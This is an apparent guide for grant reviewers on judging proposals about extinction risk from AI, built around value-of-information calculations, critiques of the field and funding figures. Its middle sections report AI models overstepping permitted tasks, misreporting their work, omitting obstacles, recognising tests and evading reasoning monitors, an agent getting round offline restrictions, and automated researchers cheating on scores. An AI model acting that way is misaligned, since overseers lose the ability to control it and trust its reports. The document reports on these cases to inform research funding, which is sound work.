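At the top of the table, being reckless or timid makes no difference. People insure their houses against events less likely than these. The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar point about the chances its author heard from people who work on AI safety, such as 10%, 20% or 50%. At the bottom of the table, protecting people now alive gives you no reason to act, and only the value of a vast future could.

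Another forum post, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk just for being improbable if its probability is above a very conservative threshold of one in a million. It accepts that a probability of 1 in 10 billion can reasonably be called Pascal's mugging. Some defenders of work on existential risk compare it with wearing a seatbelt, which also guards against a very unlikely death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that this doesn't justify *arbitrary* sacrifices for a one in a million chance. That is right, since wearing a seatbelt requires almost no sacrifice and you benefit from the habit over thousands of journeys.

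Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gives a reason for a lower threshold, about one in a billion. We are very uncertain how good or bad the world will turn out, whatever we do. Tarsney shows that if this uncertainty is great enough, a long shot can be at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of overall value, and more likely to reach some. Someone who judges outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare should then prefer the long shot, even if they don't trust expected values. The argument works for astronomical payoffs if a project raises their probability by more than about one in a billion, but not if the increase is only 1 in 10³⁰.

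These last figures measure how much a project changes the probability, which is usually far less than the probability itself. An applicant can be right that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, yet request money for a project that would lower that chance by only one in a trillion. Counting only people now alive, that reduction would save an expected 0.008 of a life, so the applicant would have to include Bostrom's future generations to justify the grant. A reviewer who accepts the 5% should therefore ask how much of it the project could remove.

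## Working out what research could change

People usually pay a surveyor to inspect a house before they buy it. The fee is worth paying because the surveyor might find rotten joists, and then the buyer would offer less or look elsewhere. But a buyer who plans to knock the house down would do so whatever the surveyor found, so even an accurate survey would be worthless to them.

The *value of information* is how much someone can expect a study's findings to improve decisions. A study has this value only if at least one possible finding would change somebody's decision. A reviewer can therefore accept that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still refuse to fund a study of that risk, because nobody would act on the result.

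### Sandberg's rule for how much effort to spend

In his Practical Ethics post, Sandberg proposes matching the effort spent checking a claim to its prior probability, its importance if true, and the later effort the check could save. Because of that last factor, which people tend to forget, a study can be worth doing even when the result is good news. The asteroid search, for example, left governments with less reason to keep rockets on standby.

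His rule leaves out the chance that the check will work. Sandberg was optimistic about this, writing that a modest investigation quite often increases our knowledge enormously and that a bit of forethought can reduce future man-made risks far more than existing ones. Both claims held for the fear that a bomb might ignite the air, but a reviewer can't assume they hold for every subject.

A commenter on the post adds that the work needed to analyse a risk of probability p grows as −log(p). By that measure, a 1-in-a-billion risk takes only three times as much work as a 1-in-1,000 risk. But it is also a million times less likely to be real, which weakens the case for analysing it far more than the extra work does.

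### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering a $10 billion programme to make AI systems safer. If the risk from AI is serious, the programme will cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives in expectation, which the government values at $1 million each, or $8 trillion altogether. If the risk isn't serious, the programme achieves nothing.

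The government thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the risk is serious. The programme's expected benefit is then $8 trillion × 1/1,000, or $8 billion. That is less than the programme costs, so the government shouldn't fund it given what it knows now.

Researchers now offer to study the risk for $2 million. If the risk is serious, they have a 10% chance of showing that it is. If it isn't serious, they will never say that it is.

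1. The chance that the study reveals a serious risk is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.
2. In that case the government runs the programme and gains $8 trillion minus $10 billion, or $7.99 trillion.
3. In every other case it does what it would have done anyway and gains nothing.
4. The study is therefore worth $7.99 trillion / 10,000, or about $800 million, which is 400 times its price.

The study will almost certainly find nothing, but it is still a bargain.

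Real studies also raise false alarms. Suppose that when the risk isn't serious, the researchers have a 1% chance of wrongly saying that it is. The government would then have about a 1% chance of wasting $10 billion, an expected loss of about $100 million, which reduces the value of the study to about $700 million. Even after an alarm, the risk would have only about a 1% chance of being serious. But 1% of $8 trillion is $80 billion, so the government should still spend the $10 billion.

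Suppose the prior for demons is one in a billion. Even with no false alarms, the study is worth only about $800, so the government should not pay $2 million for it. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the study is worth nothing, because a demon alarm would almost certainly be false and the government would ignore it.

Research breaks even at $2 million if the prior multiplied by the chance of detection is about 1 in 4 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the prior must be about 1 in 400,000.

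For other numbers, let p be the prior, d the chance of detecting a serious risk, f the false-alarm rate, B the programme's benefit if the risk is serious, and C its cost. If the government would run the programme only after an alarm, the study is worth

pd(B − C) − (1 − p)fC

If this comes out negative, the government should ignore the alarm, and the study is worth nothing.

| Prior | Chance of detection | False-alarm rate | Value of the study | Worth $2 million? |
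|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0 | $799 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% | $699 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 8% | Nothing | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 0 | $1.6 million | No |
| 1 in a billion | 10% | 0 | $799 | No |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 0 | Nothing | No |

### Where a sceptic would attack the numbers

The price of the study hardly matters in this example. The prior, the chance of detection and the value of the lives saved matter a great deal, because the calculation multiplies them together. If any one of them is ten times too high, the answer will also be ten times too high, or very nearly.

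A sceptic could accept the 1 in 1,000 prior but say that nobody knows how to detect the danger. If the chance of detection is 0.02%, the study isn't worth its price. Or the sceptic might doubt that the government would listen. If the study has a 1% chance of detecting a serious risk, and the government would act on the finding only one time in a hundred, the study is worth about $800,000.

The programme may also reduce the risk too little to justify its cost. If it would cut the chance of extinction by only one in a million even when the risk is serious, it would save 8,000 expected lives, worth $8 billion. The government shouldn't spend $10 billion on that even if it were certain of the danger, so confirming the danger wouldn't be a reason to fund the programme.

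False alarms are easier to overlook. At a false-alarm rate of 8%, the study loses all its value, even though it would still be slightly more likely to raise an alarm when the danger is real than when it isn't. Applicants like to describe how well their method would detect a danger, but they seldom volunteer how often it would raise a false alarm.

In the last row of the table, the government already thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the risk is serious. The programme's expected benefit is then $400 billion, so it should start at once. A study that found nothing would lower the 5% only to about 4.5%, and the government would carry on. In this example, the $2 million study of whether the risk is serious is worth buying only for priors between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 720. A government at 1 in 20 might instead need a study of how to reduce the risk, since making the programme 1% more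 effective would be worth another $4 billion. A reviewer who already takes the danger seriously should prefer projects that would improve the safety work.

### Tests that stopped a release

OpenAI planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September because of problems it found in its own tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do, and didn't always report its actions accurately. It would also use outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But it had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to choose between a persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its limits.

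This finding clearly changed a decision, but outsiders can't tell how bad the results were. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original newspaper report didn't name.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's safety document for that model, quoted in the commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So at least one of the problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, misleading reports to users, remains.

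Monitoring led to another decision in the same month. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Unlike in July, OpenAI's monitors were running. Mint reports that they raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training of its most capable models on tasks that use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced in November that the company now thinks it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also tests the new system by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of it.

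A reviewer should look for decisions that somebody has tied to a test result in advance. OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities define a "Critical" level of hacking skill. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that when a model reaches this level, the rules call for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But OpenAI writes the rule and grades its own test, and a model that reaches the level can still be sold, as GPT-6.1 Terra was.

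These tests measured whether a product overstepped its instructions, misreported its work or could hack, which any careful company would want to know. None of them measured the chance of extinction. They support the claim that research on misbehaving AI can change what companies do, but whether those changes make extinction less likely depends on the later steps in the misalignment argument.

### Tests that changed after they failed

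The July incidents also exposed problems with the tests. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models later showed in cybersecurity exercises. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise designed to have no solution inside the permitted area.

OpenAI built a similar test after the Hugging Face breach. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

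That may be a real success, but a model can also behave well because it has recognised the test. According to the safety document quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it is better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. In the worked example, this would lower the chance of detection, because a dangerous model would be more likely to pass. Research into whether the tests still work may therefore be a better use of money than one more test.

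### AI systems that do safety research

Another result affects what kind of safety research is worth paying people to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models. These included deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests.

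Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and shared the score with the others. To score well, a method had to improve the model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once without making it noticeably worse at general tasks. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether a method had really changed the model's behaviour.

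They measured success by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For example, if a model scored 40% for honesty before training and 91% afterwards, the method gained 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85%. Anthropic's summary of the study gives this same figure for the agents on deception, and 20% for human researchers.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further tests also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for correcting seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run,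 while the people received $150 an hour.

The contest wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues say. The people had to submit an idea without trying it out, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which the agents cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score.

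The method also needs a benchmark, and many of the problems that matter most don't have one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks whose results people can't easily check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe, which could be worse than knowing they had failed.

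So the study should change what a funder pays for, although it doesn't show that machines can take over safety research. The case for hiring someone for a year to think up a fix for a well-measured fault is now much weaker. Funders have more reason to pay for building a trustworthy test for a fault that nobody can yet measure, because agents could then search for the fix cheaply.

### The objection that it is too early

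In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, explained why he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him comparing the problem to overpopulation on Mars. He said that might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Fortune (2016) reported him saying that he didn't object to other people setting up committees to study killer robots, but he didn't want to be on one.

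Ng said that evil AI was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. This point about what research could achieve is better than the claim that the danger is unlikely, which is how people usually interpret the joke when they quote it. In the worked example, his point would lower the chance of detection. It was reasonable in 2015 because researchers had no systems that could plan a break-in, so they mostly had to study imaginary ones.

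Ng's forecast of hundreds or thousands of years may still be right about AI that could kill everyone, but it no longer follows that there is nothing useful to do now. In 2026 researchers can watch an agent exceed its permissions, change how they train it and measure the difference. Ng had become less dismissive by 2023. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* he wrote that he still couldn't see how AI could cause extinction, but felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and was asking people who could see how.

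An applicant can still propose a particular project too early. Suppose a study has a 1% chance of detecting a serious risk today, but will have a 10% chance in five years, when there are better systems to examine. With the other numbers from the worked example and no false alarms, the study is worth $80 million now and $800 million later. Waiting is better if there is more than a 10% chance that the government's decision will still be open. But $80 million is 40 times the price of the study, so the government could pay for one now and another in five years. Being early is a reason to start with a small study, unless the chance of learning anything is close to zero.

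### Questions that research can't settle

Some questions won't be any easier to answer in five years. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and by the time one exists the answer may come too late to use. Experiments also can't show how much future generations should count, and much of the disagreement about priorities depends on that question.

A study of such a question may still produce a long report with a firm conclusion. Readers can spot the problem by asking how likely the study would be to reach the same conclusion if the opposite were true. If the researchers would raise an alarm 10% of the time whether or not the risk was serious, the government would learn nothing about the risk from their alarm.

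An applicant can often replace an unanswerable question with a smaller one. For example, the test with hidden copies of agents can't show whether AI could take over the world, but a company could use the result to decide whether to improve its monitoring. The reviewer then has to judge the project by how much it would help the company make that decision.

### When research adds to the danger

Research can also make a danger worse. The setup Chen and colleagues used to make models safer could presumably also search for ways to make them more capable. A detailed study of how agents evade monitoring might help someone build agents that evade it.

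In the worked example, a tiny increase in risk is enough to cancel the benefit. If a study raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is 800 lives, or $800 million at the same value per life, which equals the study's entire value with no false alarms. Nobody can estimate such a small increase, so the calculation can't show that a project is harmless. But it gives a reviewer good reason to ask who could misuse the results, and whether the researchers could keep the dangerous details private.

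Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, consider this the worst way for the field to fail, worse than wasting money on mistaken speculation. They were criticising their own field, since Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Sandberg's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They complain that its best-known writers think new technology causes most of the risk but rarely ask how to stop that technology. Instead these writers recommend developing protective technologies first, such as well-aligned AI. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could tell, years in advance, which inventions will turn out to be safe.

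They think people dismiss bans too quickly. A 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war seems to have curtailed research on it. The treaty is a weak precedent for AI, which has far more commercial uses than weather weapons. But their question is worth asking any applicant who says that a dangerous system must be built to study it.

### Cremer and Kemp on the field's methods

Most of their paper is about how researchers study existential risk. They say that the field looks for a single event that could kill everyone, and so favours speculative dangers over well-documented ones. People can tell a more complete story about extinction with AI because there is so little evidence to contradict it. They warn that a field that works like this "will end up writing science fiction".

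One proposal is to study AI risks with the methods that researchers use for climate change and natural disasters. These methods divide a risk into four parts. With a volcano, the *hazard* is the eruption, *exposure* is what lies within its reach, *vulnerability* is how easily the eruption could damage those things, and *response* is what people do about it, which may cause harm of its own. A medium-sized eruption can be catastrophic if it hits something that everybody depends on. For AI, researchers would study how many power stations and hospitals an agent could disrupt, as well as what goals it might pursue. A government could use the findings even if no machine ever tried to take over.

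Cremer and Kemp also distrust calculations of expected value where the probabilities are low and very uncertain, because the numbers can make personal guesses look objective. The $800 million in the worked example is the kind of figure they distrust, and it would be foolish to take it to a finance ministry. A reviewer should use the calculation only to find out which guesses matter, and then discard the total.

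They suggest a simple plausibility threshold or check to keep money away from fictional dangers. They also want researchers to study the ethics of extinction separately from what might cause it, and they want a wider range of people to have a say in which risks are worth taking. They spend much of their paper criticizing a vision of the future in which enhanced humans spread through space, but research on AI agents doesn't depend on that vision.

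Cremer wrote in a forum post about the reception of *Democratising Risk* that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Grantmakers replied that they wouldn't hold such criticism against anyone, and some offered to fund more of it. Another commenter called the paper poorly argued because it took on too much at once and often asserted points without arguing for them. This criticism has some merit, since the paper covers moral philosophy, democracy and risk assessment.

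The funders' replies don't fully answer the complaint, because researchers may keep quiet about their doubts even if nobody would punish them for speaking up. If only the alarming results get published, the field's false-alarm rate goes up, and a modest rise can make a study worthless. A funder can reduce the problem by promising to publish all results and paying someone with no stake in whether the danger is real to check them.

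### Why worry lasts longest about the risks that are hardest to study

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) offers a kinder explanation for the field's interest in speculative dangers. Suppose you hear about several possible threats to humanity and reasonably give each a 10% chance of being a major one. For each threat, there is a 90% chance that a clear answer would be reassuring. Researchers get clear answers about the threats that are easy to study, and most of those turn out to be minor. The threats that are hard to study stay at 10%. People eventually worry most about the threats that are hard to study, even if these were never more dangerous than the rest.

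Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines. Each either always pays or never pays, and you think each has a 10% chance of being one that pays. The first has a model number, so you can call the manufacturer, who will probably tell you that it never pays. If so, the second machine, which has no markings, is now the better bet, although you have learned nothing about it. In the same way, it can be rational to worry more about AI than about climate change while expecting that better evidence about AI would probably be reassuring.

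The argument depends on starting at 10%. One commenter said that for about 99% of the ideas that prompt the thought "maybe that could be a huge threat", a closer look would lower the probability to 1% or less. Even if the remaining ideas all described threats that were certain to kill everyone, the starting figure should be at most 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the most plausible threats, and that most ideas, such as extinction from the loss of honeybees, should start below 1%. Another commenter thought any technology more powerful than people might deserve to start at 50%.

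Garfinkel's point also matters to funders. If people have worried about a danger for decades because nobody could analyse it, another study of the same kind will probably leave them just as worried. Applicants should be able to say what researchers can do now that they couldn't before, such as give an agent an impossible task and see whether it breaks the rules.

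## Weighing other uses of the money and setting the size of the grant

A proposal can pass every earlier check and still be a poor use of money, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. Critics of research on extinction from AI would usually rather fund work on the harms that AI systems do now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. According to the *distraction argument*, concern about extinction draws attention and money away from these harms.

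### The case that extinction is a distraction

The 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Price criticised for dismissing the danger without the expertise to do so, made a stronger argument than its headline suggests. In the passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, it warned that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build one, which helps technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that an arms race in AI-powered weapons was already making a catastrophic war more likely. If this is right, talking about doomsday caused by machines could increase the risk of such a war. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes the editorial's demand that governments consult researchers who study AI's harms and people from communities at risk of them.

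The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is more suspicious. Swoboda and colleagues report that she sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and doubts the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI to warning about it. A funder has good reason to ask whose agenda a grant would serve, though we can't judge from people's motives whether the danger is real.

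In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to a public statement, signed by company leaders and researchers, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They argued that if today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders should shut down their data centres. If the danger instead depends on a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate, they argued, other harms are more urgent, and people can start reducing them now. They added that a person using AI will be able to do terrible things long before an AI can do them alone, and that rules against future rogue systems could give more power to the companies that propose those rules.

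The dilemma leaves out dangers that are years away but also take years to prepare for. People pay into pensions for that reason. Present harms have also become harder to separate from future ones since July 2026, when AI agents broke into a real company. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare us for new ones, and a project on monitoring AI agents could do both. Their argument is a good one against letting extinction dominate the agenda, but a much weaker one against a single modest grant.

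Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they recommend regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

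The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

They find little support for any of the four effects. Investment soared, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms when their brands suffer. Google, for instance, took an image generator offline because it made biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which its chief executive called "unacceptable". In politics, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

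They also reject the second premise, because attention and money for one problem need not be taken from another. They allow for some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction. Overall, they call the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

They are persuasive about what caused the investment boom, but a few examples can't show how companies usually behave. The Californian veto also partly counts against them, because legislators had already spent time on the catastrophic risk bill before the governor rejected it, and critics say legislators' time is among the things in short supply. One of the paper's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. But the critics rarely offered any evidence of displacement.

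"Distraction" can mean that the public thinks less about present harms, that legislators spend less time on them, or that funders give less money to reduce them. The evidence differs for each.

### Whether the public stops worrying about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

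Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, it also raised their rating of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of what we would expect if it distracted them from those harms. This second effect was weaker in the third experiment and could have been due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

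In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and when researchers test that many, some will seem to come true by luck. After a correction for this, the fall just missed the usual standard for a reliable result. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11.

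These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about biased software. But the participants gave their ratings straight after reading, and they could rate every risk highly, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws the suitably modest conclusion that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* reduce alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the study leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

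The opposing theory, the *finite pool of worry*, is that people can worry only so much, so more worry about one danger means less about another. Agar and Vilaça borrowed it for their argument about charismatic threats. Weber (2006), a psychologist writing about climate change, describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers made planning decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation hadn't changed.

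The pandemic was a much larger test. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before, and on the fourth their concern fell by only a tenth of a point out of five. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

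Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern across the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. Weber, a leading supporter of the theory, co-authored this study, which provides some of the best evidence against it. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

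So attention may be limited even if worry isn't. Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry, so they tested the version of the distraction argument that already looked weaker. Lost attention could still matter, because even a moment's attention to an environmental risk can make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing, as the psychologist Leaf Van Boven says in CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). But extinction from AI may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach and colleagues say that campaigns built around it have failed to mobilise people in a sustained way.

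### Whether legislators and funders turn away

Nobody has measured how legislators divide their time between present and future harms from AI, so both sides count laws and events. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, revoked by President Trump in January 2025, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers, which suggests he hadn't forgotten present harms. The British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss. That is a fair explanation for one summit, but a government might still feel it had dealt with AI once the summit was over.

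Weber describes a tendency like this, which she calls the *single action bias*. People worried about a risk often take one step to reduce it, feel better and do nothing more. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray, for example, often stop looking and miss others. Nobody has shown that AI summits have this effect on ministers, but it seems a more likely cause of displacement than the public running out of worry.

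Funding figures so far don't show that concern about extinction has drawn money away from work on present harms. In August 2023, after heavy news coverage of extinction that spring, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant to the group. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give over $200 million to work on present harms, without specifying a period. We can't observe whether these grants would have been larger if nobody had mentioned extinction.

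A reviewer should also compare the application with what the particular funder would otherwise do with the money. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, so if it refused an application about extinction, the money might go to something unrelated to AI. But a university ethics centre choosing between a post on algorithmic bias and one on superintelligence has to give up one to fund the other.

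### How much money and how many people

The field is now far larger than it was in 2012, when the Cambridge centre had no employees. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because many entries are guesses, some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another, and two funders have no figure for 2025.

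| | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety | $168 million (2024), $351 million (2025) | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Manifund's 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving | About $570 million (2025) | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
| Full-time workers in AI safety | About 400 (2022) | About 1,100 (2025) |
| Investment in generative AI | About $3 billion (2022) | $25.2 billion (2023) |
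| Joint pledge on present harms by ten American philanthropies | None | Over $200 million (2023), over an unspecified period |

The staff figures come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which counts 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. One reader thought the count was a significant underestimate because it left out dozens of organisations.

The investment figure is old and covers only one kind of AI, so it greatly understates what companies now spend on development. Even so, everything Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026 is about 7% of that figure. This sort of comparison doesn't show by itself that safety research needs more money, though people often use it to argue that. Whether it does depends on what the next million dollars would achieve. Airlines spend far more on flying than on investigating crashes, and that may be the right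 balance.

### Why the first researchers are worth more

A problem is *neglected* if few people are working on it compared with how much useful work there is to do. The first researchers on a subject can take the easiest and most important questions. Later researchers have to choose from what is left, and some will repeat earlier work.

A common rough assumption is that each doubling of the number of researchers in a field adds the same amount of progress. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then adds as much as going from 550 to 1,100, and adding one person to a field of 10 is worth about 110 times as much as adding one to a field of 1,100.

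Suppose a grant in 2012, when perhaps ten people worked on the subject, would have done 50 times as much good as it cost. If the field had grown since then but nothing else had changed, the same grant today would do less than half as much good as it cost, and the funder should refuse it. But researchers can now study systems that didn't exist in 2012. If this makes a project ten times more likely to succeed, the grant does about four and a half times as much good as it costs. The numbers are invented, but they show why an applicant can't just repeat the arguments of 2012 and has to explain what has improved by enough to make up for the field's growth.

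A question can also be neglected inside a crowded field. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on getting AI systems to accept correction, which is central to the misalignment argument. According to Manifund, its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Larger funders may support the same subject under other names, so total funding may be higher. But a reviewer who asks only whether "AI safety" is neglected could easily overlook a question that hardly anyone is studying. Neglect alone doesn't justify a grant, though, because questions that aren't worth studying, such as the risk from demons, are neglected too.

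The field may now lack grantmakers more than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that very few people can vet the projects. It says a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving has an obvious reason to make the job sound important, but Manifund's figures suggest something similar. The 13 funders have about 140 staff in total to handle the expected $1.85 billion. When reviewers are this short of time, they can approve bad proposals as well as good ones.

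### Who chooses the questions

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money expected in 2026. If its staff overlook a question or share a mistaken assumption, much of the field may do the same, because researchers tend to write the proposals they think somebody will fund.

Some funders also have a financial interest in AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's team on AI risks. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, but by 1 November the foundation hadn't published the list of grants it said it was finalising in June. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. A company might prefer to fund research on faults it can fix before releasing a model,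 rather than research on whether to release the model at all. Outsiders would find this preference hard to detect, because every project the company funded could be good.

Funders have adopted rules to protect their independence. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it won't profit from the policies it funds. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Neither rule prevents a funder from favouring people who agree with it. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, withdrew its recommendation for a grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A funder is entitled to do that, but other applicants may become more careful about what they say.

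Before accepting such money, an applicant should find out who can delay or block publication. A reviewer can ask whether the funder would be happy with a finding that the danger is small, or that a profitable product shouldn't go on sale.

### A ladder of commitment

A funder can respond to a danger with something smaller than a new institute. The costs below are rough suggestions, and each larger grant also requires the evidence needed for all the smaller ones.

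| Commitment | Rough cost | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One person's spare time | A few evenings | A mechanism with no link already known to be false |
| Periodic review | A week or two every year | The person couldn't refute the claim, but nobody can do useful research on it yet |
| Scoping study | $200,000 | A smaller question that researchers could answer, and somebody who would act on the answer |
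| Small group | $2 million over two or three years | A trial showing that the method can tell a dangerous case from a safe one |
| Large programme | $20 million or more | Results that other teams have reproduced, decisions that depend on them, and more good questions than the existing researchers can handle |

People forget the option of periodic review. It suits a claim that is plausible but premature, as Andrew Ng thought evil AI was in 2015. The reviewer writes down what would justify another look, such as an AI agent breaking into a real network, and checks once a year whether it has happened. Without this check, people who dismissed a claim for good reasons may keep dismissing it long after those reasons no longer apply.

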